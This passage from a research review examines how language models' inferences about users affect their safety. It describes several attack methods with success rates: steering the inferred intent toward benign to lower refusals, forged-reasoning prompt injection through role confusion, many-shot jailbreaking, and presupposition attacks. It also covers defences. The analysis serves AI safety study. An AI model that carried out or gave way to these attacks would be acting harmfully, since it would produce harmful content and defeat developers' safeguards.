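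Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, tested the effect of inferred intent on newer models. They first had a model read a conversation and answer multiple-choice questions about the user, such as whether the user's intent was benign or adversarial. They then compressed the model's internal state at the end of the conversation into 128 numbers and inserted these into a copy that had not seen the conversation. They adjusted the compression until the copy gave the same answers about the user. The 128 numbers thus summarise what the model has inferred, and researchers can change that inference by editing them:

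h′ = h + αBΔv

Here h is the model's internal activity, and Δv is the direction from the average adversarial user to the average benign user in the compressed summary. B converts that direction back into the model's own format, and α sets the strength of the edit.

Editing the user intent inferred by Llama-3.1-8B to be more benign reduced its refusal rate for harmful requests from 98% to 62%, with no change to the requests. Random edits of the same size and an edit to the user's inferred gender had much weaker effects.

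The edit may have changed a general judgement that the conversation was safe, rather than only the model's impression of the user, because the directions for benign intent, trust in AI, tolerance of errors and a friendly manner were nearly the same (an average similarity of 0.91, where 1 means identical). The earlier study has a similar problem, because its selfishness direction closely resembled its refusal direction (0.88). But subtracting the refusal direction had a much smaller effect than subtracting the selfishness direction, which suggests that the impression of the user had some effect of its own.

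Both studies are good evidence that what a model infers about a user can change what it does. They are weaker evidence that an attacker can easily exploit this, because steering requires access to a model's internal activity.

### Stated and implied backgrounds

People rarely state their background before asking a question, but it often shows in how they write. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared stated background with dialect by asking two open-weight models to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts, the user gave a short bio describing himself as a Black, White or Singaporean man working as a sales executive. In others, the user gave no bio but worded the request in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), Singlish (Singaporean English) or standard English.

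Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused. Gemma-3-12B failed to complete 1,743 of about 13,200 openings, but it declined outright in only 38 of these cases. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt:

| Signal of the user's background | Evasions by Gemma, out of about 2,200 |
|---|---|
| Bio: Black | 630 |
| Bio: White or Singaporean (average of the two) | 424 |
| No bio, AAVE | 116 |
| No bio, standard English | 95 |
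| No bio, Singlish | 16 |

Haq and Saldías describe a "dialect jailbreak", in which dialect gets past safeguards that a stated identity triggers, but their counts support a narrower conclusion. AAVE didn't bypass the safeguards, since Gemma evaded slightly more often when the request was in AAVE than when it was in standard English without a bio. The bio made the main difference, and even the White and Singaporean bios produced more than four times as many evasions as standard English alone. Race still mattered, since the Black bio produced the most. Singlish did reduce evasions, but the researchers tested only one wording for each dialect, so something else about that wording may be responsible. Because the task was to finish encyclopedia sentences, the experiment doesn't show whether dialect would make a model more willing to help with something dangerous.

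The effects on answer quality were small. With a Black or Singaporean bio, answers were slightly less similar to the original Wikipedia text than with a White bio, by about 0.01 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. This gap shrank with AAVE and reversed with Singlish. Users who wrote in dialect also got blunter answers. In answers about the politician Jesse Jackson Jr., users with a Black or Singaporean bio got vague phrases such as "legal trouble", while dialect users were told that he had been convicted of corruption and gone to prison. Haq and Saldías treat this as a loss of protection, though the blunter answer is also more informative.

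A model may also represent a stated background differently from an inferred one. Holmov and colleagues trained probes to identify users' traits from prompts that opened with an explicit or stereotyped cue. For Llama, the probes scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts, but only 0.43 at identifying what the model had inferred from conversations without such a cue. Probes trained on those conversations scored about 0.7 on both. Experiments that state the user's background may therefore be unreliable for predicting how a model treats someone whose background it infers from the way they write.

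Some products supply the user's identity automatically. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, puts the account's e-mail address in the model's input, and a model may also find a name in the user's files. In *User awareness in frontier models* (2026), Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues used an e-mail address and a short memory file to present Claude with 280 different user identities, none of which it could check. Seventy belonged to well-known people in AI, and the rest to celebrities, ordinary people, and invented employees of the AI figures' organisations.

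On borderline requests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused well-known AI figures about as often as anyone else, but it treated some individuals very differently. It was 7.3 percentage points less likely to be suspicious of Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, than of an ordinary user, and 8.1 points more likely to give her the requested content. It was 14 points more likely to be suspicious of the linguist Emily Bender and 13 points less likely to give her the content. Zhong and colleagues stress that these differences reflect what models learned in training and imply nothing about the people themselves. When they repeated the experiment with another model, GLM-5.2, they found no significant differences in suspicion between individuals.

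Askell's published e-mail address reduced suspicion by 11 points, compared with 3.3 points for an address the researchers had constructed from her name and employer. Anyone can copy a published address into a file, so the stronger cue was easy to fake. But even the published address did not reduce outright refusals much, and the researchers judged none of the resulting content to be truly harmful.

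Claude mentioned the user's identity in its reasoning in fewer than 1% of the trials the researchers checked. But when the memory file described an unknown employee as someone who tested Claude for misbehaviour, Claude mentioned the user or the possibility of a test much more often in its reasoning. It also became about 4 points less confident that it would act as it had said in an ethical dilemma. With reasoning switched off, 45% of this shift in confidence remained, compared with at least 80% of the shift for well-known people. A developer who monitors a model's reasoning would therefore be more likely to catch the influence of a stated role than that of a name the model recognises.

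### Who wrote this text?

A model also has to work out which parts of its input come from the user. It receives everything as one stream, and software inserts tags to mark the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's own reasoning, its replies, and material from tools such as a web browser. The tags are meant to determine how much authority each part has. The model should follow the user's instructions and trust its own reasoning, but treat a web page only as information. The tags are reliable evidence, unlike a user's claim to be a teacher, because on a hosted service users and web pages cannot produce real ones.

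Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models rely more on how text sounds than on its tags to identify its source. They call the resulting mistakes, in which a model treats text from one source as if it came from another, "role confusion". To measure this, they wrapped each passage of ordinary web text in each of the five kinds of tag and trained a probe to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the words were the same under every tag, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag.

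The researchers next applied the probe to a gardening conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. With the correct tags, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. With every tag removed, the average was still 83%. When the researchers put the whole conversation inside user tags, it was again 85%, and the probe gave the same text only a 2% probability of coming from the user. The style of the reasoning evidently had the same internal effect as a reasoning tag, and outweighed a tag that contradicted it.

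Prompt injection usually involves a different mismatch, in which a command inside a web page sounds as though the user wrote it. Ye and colleagues reproduced this in four models by placing users' messages from real conversations inside tool tags. The probes still gave a probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from a user, and at most 20% that it came from a tool.

To test whether the confusion matters in practice, the researchers added forged reasoning to harmful requests. Another model wrote the forgeries in the style of the target's reasoning and included a justification for complying. The forgeries raised the attack success rate against six OpenAI models from at most 4% to an average of 60%, ranging from 17% for the most resistant model to over 80% for the least. In a second test, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a private file. Adding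 forged reasoning to the command raised the attack's success rate, which had been near zero for most models, to between 56% and 70%.

The quality of the argument hardly mattered. Forgeries with absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. But when a model rewrote the forgeries to keep the argument and remove the characteristic style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The models seem to have processed the forgeries as their own earlier conclusions, and so did not check them as they would a user's claims.

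The probe's scores also predicted which attacks would work. Among 626 attempts, those scored as least like reasoning succeeded 9% of the time, and those scored as most like reasoning succeeded 90% of the time. This partly restates the previous result, because half of the attempts were the rewritten versions. A separate test of 1,000 hidden commands in web pages avoids that problem. The researchers varied only the text that introduced the command, which sometimes claimed that the command came from the user. Success rose from 2% for the commands that looked least like a user's to 70% for those that looked most like one. A bare claim about the source, which any web page could contain, often made the command look more like a user's.

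These experiments are the strongest evidence in this area that attackers can easily supply cues. The attackers needed no access to the model's internals, and they used a cue they could forge to override one they could not. But Ye and colleagues studied the internal effects in only a few open-weight models, and the forged-reasoning attack no longer works as well. They report in *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, a June 2026 write-up, that leading closed models can mostly resist it.

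Ye and colleagues are not reassured by how current models seem to resist hidden commands and forged reasoning. A model could ignore a hidden command because it registers that the text came from a tool, or because it recognises a familiar kind of attack. The first defence would work however the attacker phrased the command, but the second may fail when the command is reworded. The researchers think current models rely mainly on the second, and that newer ones resist forged reasoning by learning to distrust reasoning that doesn't sound like their own. This could make a model doubt its own conclusions too.

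Ye and colleagues propose training models to keep text from different sources distinct in their internal activity, whatever the text sounds like. In the meantime, a developer could run a probe alongside the model and raise an alarm when the probe classifies text from a tool as the user's. They tested neither idea as a defence. The alarm would also have to tolerate harmless mismatches, because ordinary web pages contain plenty of text that sounds like a person giving instructions.

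### Opinions without an attacker

A model may treat a user's stated belief as a sign of the answer the user would like. This sycophancy can occur without an attacker, since users who say what they believe are usually not trying to manipulate anyone. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with users' incorrect opinions 63.7% of the time on average, even though the users gave no supporting argument.

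Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, measured how this depends on the way a user conveys an opinion. They gave six models the same question with a nudge towards one answer or away from it, and calculated

S = log₁₀(P(answer | nudge towards it) / P(answer | nudge away from it))

A tiny constant added to both probabilities avoids division by zero. A score of 0 means the nudge made no difference, and a score of 1 means the model gave the answer ten times as often when nudged towards it. The questions had no agreed answer and included moral disputes from Reddit, contested yes-or-no questions, and choices between two answers to a question.

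On the moral disputes, averages ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3, meaning that nudging made the answer about 1.3 times as likely for Claude and 3.3 times as likely for Mistral. More confident nudges generally had larger effects.

The form of the sentence also mattered. When Llama 4 Scout chose between two answers, a confident nudge phrased as a command scored 1.83, meaning the model picked that answer nearly 70 times as often when nudged towards it. One phrased as a question scored 0.02. Bhalla and Gligorić cite similar results from Dubois and colleagues, who found much less sycophancy when users asked questions than when they made statements.

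A leading question is closer to a hint than a statement or command is, so these results suggest that less direct opinions have less influence. Claude Haiku 4.5 even moved away from the suggested answer on contested questions. When the nudge was a confident question, it gave that answer only about a ninth as often as when it was nudged toward the opposite one. These results are somewhat reassuring about hints, but all of the nudges were fairly open. Telling a model which answer to pick is also close to an ordinary instruction, and a model that obeys it hasn't necessarily inferred anything about the user.

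*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models on about 42,000 questions and worded the user's opinion in 21 ways. Each question had one verifiable answer, so deferring to a mistaken user was plainly an error. Every model was less accurate when the user suggested a wrong answer. Average accuracy fell most, from 0.57 to 0.28, when the wording presented the opinion as shared by the user and the model.

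That wording asked "What do we think the answer is?" just after stating what "we" thought. A model could take this as a request to repeat the group's view, and the wrong answer would then correctly answer the question as worded. The question also presupposes that the model agrees, and a model that accepts this may not consider whether it does. Seo and colleagues did not separate these explanations. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) criticise such research more broadly in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*. They point out that sycophancy is hard to distinguish from related behaviour, and that researchers have not checked whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic.

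### Do models discount what they can't check?

Anyone can claim to be a teacher. One could therefore object that better inference about users will make easily faked cues less useful to an attacker, because models will learn to give unverifiable claims little weight.

The results on claimed expertise seem at first to support this. In Seo and colleagues' study, accuracy differed by at most 0.02 depending on whether users claimed relevant expertise, claimed expertise in another field or said they had none. *When Truth Is Overridden* found that a user's stated level of expertise changed the rate of agreement by no more than 4.4 percentage points in any model.

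The models followed wrong opinions from self-declared experts and admitted novices about equally. They seem to have ignored the credentials without becoming more cautious about the opinions, since a model that discounted unsupported claims would have kept its own answer.

The models also gave weight to other claims that are just as hard to check. Users who sounded unsure had the least influence, even though a liar can easily sound sure. Attributing a wrong answer to an unnamed expert cut accuracy by 0.16, the second-largest drop in the study, while a user's own claim to be an expert made almost no difference. It is hard to see why a user's report of an expert's opinion should be more trustworthy than an expert's own, though a good judge of people might have reasons to treat these cases differently. Seo and colleagues did find that larger models were better at resisting wrong opinions, which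 fits the objection, but this may only reflect higher confidence in the correct answers.

Models can also be fooled by an imitation that seems more typical than the real thing. In the role-confusion experiments, forged reasoning scored higher on the probe for reasoning than the model's own did (79% against 68%), probably because the forgeries contained more of the model's characteristic phrases. A perceptive reader might have found that excess suspicious, much as the better homework chatbot treated a user's repeated mentions of being a teacher as a warning sign.

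Models may be able to discount an opinion better than they usually do. Bhalla and Gligorić first tried telling models not to be sycophantic, which helped some models only partly and made others worse. They then had the models work through what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite or nothing at all. On contested questions with confident nudges, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 1.40 to 0.02, and most other models also came close to zero. Bhalla and Gligorić report that the models still responded to genuine evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5, which already resisted the nudges, overcorrected and leaned further against the user's suggestion.

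## Many-shot jailbreaking and model size

In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker fills the input with an invented dialogue in which an assistant answers one harmful request after another, then puts the real request at the end. Each invented exchange is a demonstration, or "shot". Together, the demonstrations are evidence about the kind of reply that comes next, even though the dialogue contains no instruction to drop the model's rules and the attacker doesn't have to pretend to be anyone.

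The attack became practical in 2023, when the longest input a model could read grew from about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, to as many as ten million. Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), generated hundreds of demonstrations using a model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. They shuffled the demonstrations, added a new request and sent the whole dialogue as a single query. The basic version needs the kind of access software developers have. A pupil using the homework chatbot through its website can't rewrite the chatbot's earlier replies, but could paste in a fake transcript.

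Five demonstrations had no effect on Claude 2.0, Anthropic's leading model of 2023, but 256 worked consistently on tasks that ranged from insulting the user to producing violent or deceitful content. The rate of harmful answers to requests for help with misuse was still rising when the input reached nearly 70,000 tokens. The researchers also put yes-or-no questions about malevolent traits, such as psychopathy, to Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. About 128 demonstrations were enough to make all five models give the harmful answers.

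### The power law

Success rates say little while an attack is still failing, because they stay near zero. Anil and colleagues therefore measured the probability that the model assigned to a harmful answer, even when it would not have given that answer. The average followed a simple formula:

−E[log P(harmful answer after n demonstrations)] = C·n^(−α) + K

P is the probability of the harmful answer and n is the number of demonstrations. The logarithm of a probability is negative, so the minus sign makes the quantity positive, and a lower value means a more successful attack. E stands for the average over many requests and many sets of demonstrations. C sets how unlikely the harmful answer is at the start, α sets how quickly demonstrations make it more likely, and K is the level that remains however many demonstrations the attacker adds. When K is zero, a graph with logarithmic scales on both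 axes shows a straight line. C determines the line's intercept, or starting height, and the exponent α determines its slope. (In the belief-dynamics equation α had nearly the opposite role, since a larger value there meant that further examples lost force sooner.)

The exponent matters more than the intercept in the long run. Suppose K is zero and an attacker wants the left-hand side to fall to 1, which corresponds to a probability of about 37%. Setting C·n^(−α) equal to 1 gives n = C^(1/α).

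| C | α | Probability after one demonstration | Demonstrations needed to reach 37% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 1 in 3,000 | 64 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 1 in 9 million | 256 |
| 16 | 0.75 | 1 in 9 million | 40 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 1 in 3,000 | 4,096 |

Safety training that doubles C makes the harmful answer 3,000 times less likely after one demonstration, but the attacker needs only four times as many demonstrations to overcome it. If the training also makes the model learn faster from its input, with an exponent of 0.75, the attacker needs only 40 demonstrations, which is fewer than before the training. Halving the original exponent would help far more, although a test with one demonstration would show no improvement. Raising K would also help, because a K of 5 would keep the typical probability of the harmful answer below about 0.7%, however many demonstrations the attacker used.

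### Larger models learned faster

Anil and colleagues attacked models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, all trained with reinforcement learning. The larger models tended to have larger exponents, so they needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given probability of a harmful answer. The researchers warned that bigger models might be even more susceptible unless developers found a fix that preserved the models' other abilities.

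That remedy is hard to find because learning quickly from examples is also useful. A model that picks up a translation style or a filing system from a few examples saves its users a lot of explaining, and the larger models learned faster on many tasks. The evidence on size is narrow, however. It comes from a single family of models from 2023, so it can't show what happens when a developer changes the training as well as the size.

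### What safety training changes

Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training, whether supervised training on sample responses or reinforcement learning, raised the power law's intercept without changing its exponent. Harmful answers became less likely when the prompt contained no demonstrations, but additional demonstrations were as effective as before.

Next they trained models on attacks of up to ten demonstrations paired with harmless replies, then tested them on attacks with as many as 30. The intercept rose again and the exponent hardly changed. A higher intercept may be enough protection for a product that accepts only short inputs. But attackers can combine methods, and when the researchers added a known jailbreak that exploits a model's tendency to be helpful, harmful answers became more likely at every length they tested.

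Arora and colleagues offer an explanation in Bayesian terms. Suppose the model weighs two possibilities: that this is a context in which the assistant complies with harmful requests, or that it is not. Let ρ₁ and ρ₂ be their prior probabilities, and let P₁ and P₂ be the probability of a harmful answer under each. The probability of a harmful answer after n demonstrations is then

p(n) = (ρ₁P₁^(kn+1) + ρ₂P₂^(kn+1)) / (ρ₁P₁^(kn) + ρ₂P₂^(kn))

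where k sets how much a single demonstration counts. Since P₁ is larger than P₂, the terms with P₂ shrink towards nothing as n grows, and p(n) approaches P₁. If P₁ is 0.9, the model ends up giving the harmful answer 90% of the time whether the prior was one in ten or one in a million. Training that lowers ρ₁ therefore only delays the attack. To limit the attack for good, training would have to lower P₁, which represents what the model knows about how such an assistant behaves.

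To test whether training changes a model's priors or its knowledge of each source, the researchers built small models that had learned to continue sequences from five artificial sources. They trained the models further on one source alone, then used demonstrations to elicit the other four. A modest amount of supervised training changed the priors sharply but not the models' knowledge of each source. Larger models needed more training before their priors shifted. If the same holds for real models, size helps the attacker in two ways, because a larger model learns faster from demonstrations and needs more training to lose the prior that developers want to remove.

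Preference training changed what the models knew, but it lowered the probabilities for the wanted source as well as the unwanted ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, instruction training lowered only the prior. Arora and colleagues suggest that developers may use too little computation on this training, compared with pretraining, to change what a model knows.

The two studies agree that safety training changed the starting point more than the response to demonstrations. The second study's result warrants some caution because it separates priors from knowledge only by fitting a formula, and every formula the researchers tried fitted worse as preference training continued.

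### Defences that changed the slope

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) got a different result in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, a mixture of ordinary conversations, number puzzles and many-shot attacks that ended in an appropriate reply. In half of the attacks, they used invented labels instead of the tags that normally mark the user and the assistant. This imitated attacks on systems that strip the real tags from user input, a precaution known as input sanitization.

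The training flattened the slope on all four sets of attacks, two of which came from sources not used in the training. After 48 demonstrations of an assistant insulting its user, the original model replied appropriately 3% to 4% of the time, as judged by two other models. The retrained model did so 97% to 100% of the time. It could still learn a new task from examples in its input, and it wrongly refused fewer harmless requests than before. However, the judges preferred the original model's style in long, friendly conversations.

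Ackerman and Panickssery credit the invented labels for the difference from the 2024 result, but attack length may matter as much. Their training attacks contained up to 49 or 65 demonstrations, depending on the set, and their test attacks contained at most 48, so the model was never tested on attacks longer than those it was trained on. Anil and colleagues trained on at most ten demonstrations and tested on up to three times as many. On one set of harmful questions, the slope did not disappear, and Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that roughly 256 demonstrations would break the retrained model, which would take four times more text than it can process. The change in slope is encouraging, but they tested only one small model.

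Removing the real tags was a good defence by itself on three of the four sets. This conflicts with the earlier study, in which changing the tags seemed to make the attack more effective on Claude 2.0. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that Llama 3.1 8B couldn't make sense of the unfamiliar labels. If so, the protection would weaken as models got better at working out who is speaking.

Changes to the input can also help, but their position matters. Anil and colleagues put examples of refusals before an attack of 205 demonstrations, which cut the attack's success rate only from 61% to 54%. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared positions on Llama 3.1 8B. One example of a refusal cut the attack success rate from 63.5% to 58% when placed at the start of the input, to 42.5% in the middle, and to 4.2% at the end, after the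 real request. The added text barely affected performance on ordinary tasks.

Models evidently give a refusal different weight depending on where it appears, whereas an ideal reasoner counting independent examples would not, so the Bayesian formula can at best describe their average behavior. Chen and colleagues instead describe the attack as a brief, temporary form of fine-tuning. As they added demonstrations, the model's internal activity for the same harmful request moved step by step from the region typical of harmful requests to the region typical of harmless ones. They argue mathematically that this movement approximates the effect of training on the same examples. Their argument relies on the changes being small, and the measured drift would also be consistent with the model gradually inferring that the request was acceptable.

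### Newer models

Many-shot jailbreaking still has some effect on models released since 2024, but much less than on Claude 2.0. In Chen and colleagues' tests without any defence, it succeeded about 10% of the time against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 63.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and 39.5% for Qwen2.5 7B. It is unclear how many demonstrations these figures reflect, because the main results give the number as 32, but a later passage gives 64 for the Llama figure and 256 for the Qwen figure. With 256 demonstrations, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers 11% and 12% of the time.

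Other attacks did far better against the same models. One that adapts its messages to the model's replies over several turns succeeded 89% of the time against GPT-4o on the same requests. A model with a low success rate for many-shot jailbreaking may therefore still be easy to manipulate through a conversation.

The 10% may be too high. Chen and colleagues scored answers with Llama Guard 3, a program that flags harmful content. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) warns that this scorer can't distinguish harmful text that answers the request from harmful text repeated from the prompt, and a many-shot prompt contains hundreds of harmful passages. With a scorer that judges the answer to the specific request, harmfulness in unmodified models still rose with the number of demonstrations, so poor scoring alone doesn't explain the result.

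Anthropic has run the same many-shot test on several generations of its models. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, a safety report from May 2025, Anthropic says the model complied with about 25% of requests for harmful advice after a many-shot prompt. The rate was nearly the same for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and for Claude 3 Opus, which is more than a year older than Opus 4. Anthropic adds that safeguards separate from the model also protect against the gravest misuse.

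These models became much more capable, but their vulnerability to the attack stayed the same. If vulnerability depended only on capability, as the size trend in the Claude 2.0 family might suggest, the success rate should have risen. Better safety training may have offset faster learning, or the exponent may have stopped growing. A single success rate can't distinguish these explanations, but the full curve could.

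### Is this pragmatic inference?

Each demonstration openly shows an assistant complying, so a model that continues the pattern may be no better at reading hints than a person who copies the previous answer on a form. But the demonstrations don't state how far the pattern extends, and a result from Anil and colleagues on this point looks more like inference.

"Many-shot Jailbreaking" describes an experiment in which Claude 2.0 was asked for help with deception after reading demonstrations of an assistant complying with harmful requests on other topics. The attack failed when every demonstration was about discrimination. When the demonstrations covered all the topics except deception, it worked about as well as it did with demonstrations of deception. The model responded as if it had inferred from the variety of the examples that it was expected to comply with requests in general. Similarly,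 a homework chatbot that has written out full answers in maths, French and history will probably do so in chemistry, while one that has done so only in maths may just be a maths solver.

Copying could explain some of this, since a varied set of examples is more likely to include a request that resembles the new one, such as an illegal scheme that happens to involve lying. But the researchers found the same pattern for most of the topics they tried, and each additional topic makes chance resemblance a less plausible explanation.

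Experiments with altered tags support the same conclusion. Swapping the user and assistant tags, translating them, or replacing them with "Question" and "Answer" did not substantially change the exponent. Over successive demonstrations, the model's internal representations of the altered tags came to resemble those of the real ones. The model inferred from the pattern alone which party was the user and which was the assistant. Style similarly outweighed tags in the role-confusion experiments.

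As a third piece of evidence, Anil and colleagues found that adding text before and after the attack to warn the model against being jailbroken cut the success rate of the 205-demonstration attack from 61% to 2%. A model that was only copying the pattern should have kept complying, since the demonstrations had not changed. The warning may have led the model to treat the demonstrations as planted, but it may also have worked as an ordinary instruction to refuse. Anil and colleagues did not test how much the warning would interfere with harmless requests.

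However, the exposure argument is about a few faint hints, while many-shot jailbreaking uses hundreds of explicit examples. The roughly six biographical facts that made Llama adopt Hitler's identity, none of them about politics, are a much closer match.

Anil and colleagues found that performance on ordinary tasks, including trivia, logic and common-sense questions, also improves with more demonstrations along the same kind of power law, though these examples convey little about anyone's intentions. They take this as some evidence that the attack uses the same mechanisms as in-context learning in general. They also showed that two simple mechanisms for continuing repeated patterns can produce power laws in a simplified mathematical model. Neither mechanism represents a speaker or the speaker's intentions. These results show that the attack could work without any inference about intent, but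 they don't establish that it does, because very different processes can follow the same curve.

Many-shot jailbreaking therefore supports some parts of the exposure argument much better than others. Text that an attacker controls can change how a model behaves on topics the text never mentions, even if it contains no instruction to do so. Safeguards can also lag, since the training methods of 2024 forced attackers to use longer prompts but did not stop the attack, although results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that developers can do better. The attack does little to support the claim that models are exposed *because* they have become better at inferring unstated intent. Larger models are better at almost everything, so their scores on tests of implicature and their speed of learning from harmful demonstrations would rise together even if neither influenced the other.

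Running a many-shot attack on several copies of one model, only some of them trained to read hints, could separate the effect of pragmatic skill from that of model size. A larger power-law exponent α in the trained copies would link the attack to pragmatic skill, but a change in the coefficient C alone would not.

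## Implied harm, and intent inference as a defence

Many-shot jailbreaking requires little pragmatic skill, so it can't show whether that skill makes a model vulnerable. Chen, Zi and colleagues (2026), in *When Humans Leave Context Unsaid*, tested an attack that does require it, in which the target model must infer what a prejudiced remark presupposes or implies and then develop the idea itself.

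### Drawing out what a remark implies

A remark can be prejudiced without containing an offensive word. "She drives a van, but she's considerate" implies that van drivers are usually inconsiderate, and a filter for insults would miss it. Chen and colleagues used material about real social groups from three existing datasets. The first supplied 225 everyday scenarios covering nine kinds of identity, such as age, religion and disability, to which they added a sentence conveying a stereotype. The second supplied 249 hostile social media posts, and the third 250 requests for computer code that treats a group unfairly.

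In the main version of the attack, the model first identified the presupposition behind the attitude of the person who made the remark or request. It then drew conclusions from that presupposition or, for the third dataset, wrote code based on it. A second version used the implicature instead. For comparison, the researchers tried a single direct request and two older attacks, ActorAttack and Crescendo, which lead up to a harmful request over several turns. Another model judged whether each final reply contained harmful content.

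The targets were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. Their average attack success rates were as follows:

| Dataset | Direct request | ActorAttack | Crescendo | Presupposition | Implicature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes | 54% | 56% | 46% | 94% | 98% |
| Hostile posts | 7% | 5% | 3% | 80% | 78% |
| Discriminatory code | 9% | 8% | 3% | 60% | 25% |
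| All three | 23.3% | 23.3% | 17.6% | 77.7% | 66.8% |

Raising Claude Opus 5.5's reasoning effort from low to maximum reduced the presupposition version's success rate only a little, from 95% to 80% on stereotypes, from 88% to 82% on hostile posts and from 70% to 65% on code.

### Too much skill or too little?

The attack seems to support the view that skill at inferring unstated meaning makes a model more vulnerable, because a model that couldn't identify the presupposition couldn't develop it. Three annotators checked 100 cases and unanimously judged the models' inferences relevant in 96% of those using presuppositions and 98% of those using implicatures.

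Chen and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They blame safety training, which mostly pairs openly harmful requests with refusals and so teaches a model little about harm that depends on unstated context. They recommend *more* pragmatic reasoning, so that a model can infer where a conversation is leading and what the user wants, and refuse if necessary. They also suggest that models "struggle to capture what is implicitly conveyed", which is hard to reconcile with the annotators' verdicts. The models identified and stated the prejudiced assumption but did not treat it as a reason to stop. Better inference would not help unless it also affected the decision to stop.

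Other work supports the complaint about safety training. *The AI Safety Illusion* examined AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests, and found that they rely too heavily on words with overtly negative connotations. Models that had seemed reasonably safe failed once the researchers removed those words. In *Beyond Context*, Hussain, Salahuddin and Papadimitratos (2025) got past the safeguards of several leading chatbots with emotional framing, gradual disclosure and academic pretexts. They blame the models' inability to recognise intent. But a model that answers a disguised request may have recognised the intent and answered anyway, and an attack success rate doesn't separate these cases.

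The attack also fits the exposure argument poorly, because that argument concerns models acting on inferences that nobody asked for. For example, a pupil who mentions marking hopes that the homework chatbot will draw the conclusion unprompted. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, explicitly asked for the inference and named the linguistic concept, which they found helped the models produce plausible answers.

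It is also debatable how many of the replies were harmful. If a history teacher asked the homework chatbot what a propaganda poster takes for granted about a minority, and what people who believed it would have concluded, a good answer would count as a successful attack. The judge saw only the final reply, and for stereotypes and hostile posts its instructions counted prejudiced content even if the reply attributed it to someone else or criticised it. The standard was stricter for code, which had to contain a usable unfair rule. Success was lowest for code, but the 60% rate for presuppositions is hard to dismiss, because such code would discriminate no matter whose views it reflected.

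The comparison with older attacks was also uneven. For the hostile posts, the direct request was to write similar ones, and ActorAttack and Crescendo ended with the same request, but the new attack's request was to explain the poster's beliefs. Many people would explain a bigot's beliefs but refuse to write the bigot's next post, and a model that did the same would produce much of the gap in the table.

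Chen and colleagues did not measure the models' pragmatic skill, so they could not test whether it predicts how often the attack succeeds. Averaged over the three datasets, the presupposition version succeeded 85% of the time against Claude Opus 5.5, 84% against Gemini, 75% against GPT-6.1 Sol and 68% against Qwen. Qwen may have the least pragmatic skill of the four, but it also complied least with direct requests (12%, against 22% to 35% for the others), so the attack may have succeeded less often because Qwen refuses more. Chen and colleagues studied only stereotypes, hate and discrimination. They left out other harms because those usually come with explicit wording that existing safety training can catch.

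### Stating the intent before answering

If models often infer a harmful purpose without acting on it, one remedy is to make them state the purpose before they reply. *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) does this with two added instructions and no training. The first has the model state the essential intention behind the user's message, with attention to safety, ethics and the law. The second has it answer with that intention in mind while strictly following safety policy.

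Across eight models, most of them now very dated, this cut attack success rates by an average of 48 percentage points. For the five most vulnerable models, the average fell from 73% to 4%. The extra step slowed responses, with Vicuna-7B, for example, needing 17 seconds per request instead of 10. Combining the two steps into one avoided this delay and worked almost as well for the two Vicuna models. It worked less well for the weaker ChatGLM-6B, where one set of attacks succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 6% under the full procedure.

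Correct inference explains only part of this improvement. When Zhang and colleagues replaced every stated intention with a placeholder or random words, attacks still succeeded less than 10% of the time, far below the rate without the defence. They attribute this to the format of the exchange. The reminder to follow safety policy may also explain much of it, since it was still present in these tests.

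In other results, models recognised harmful intent but complied anyway. On one set of attacks, most of the models could identify the hidden intention more than 90% of the time, but without the defence they gave safe replies only about 30% of the time. Even with the defence, models that recognised nearly every intention gave harmful replies between 0.3% and 19.3% of the time. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to how safe each model was to begin with.

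The defence did worse against more persistent attacks. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) tested it against PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting a harmful request until it works. Intention Analysis cut PAIR's success rate from 88% to 32% on Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 98% to 60% on GPT-4.1-mini and from 99% to 89% on Qwen-2.5-7B. In the examples Yeo and colleagues examined, the stated intention often repeated the attacker's cover story.

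### Training models to infer intent

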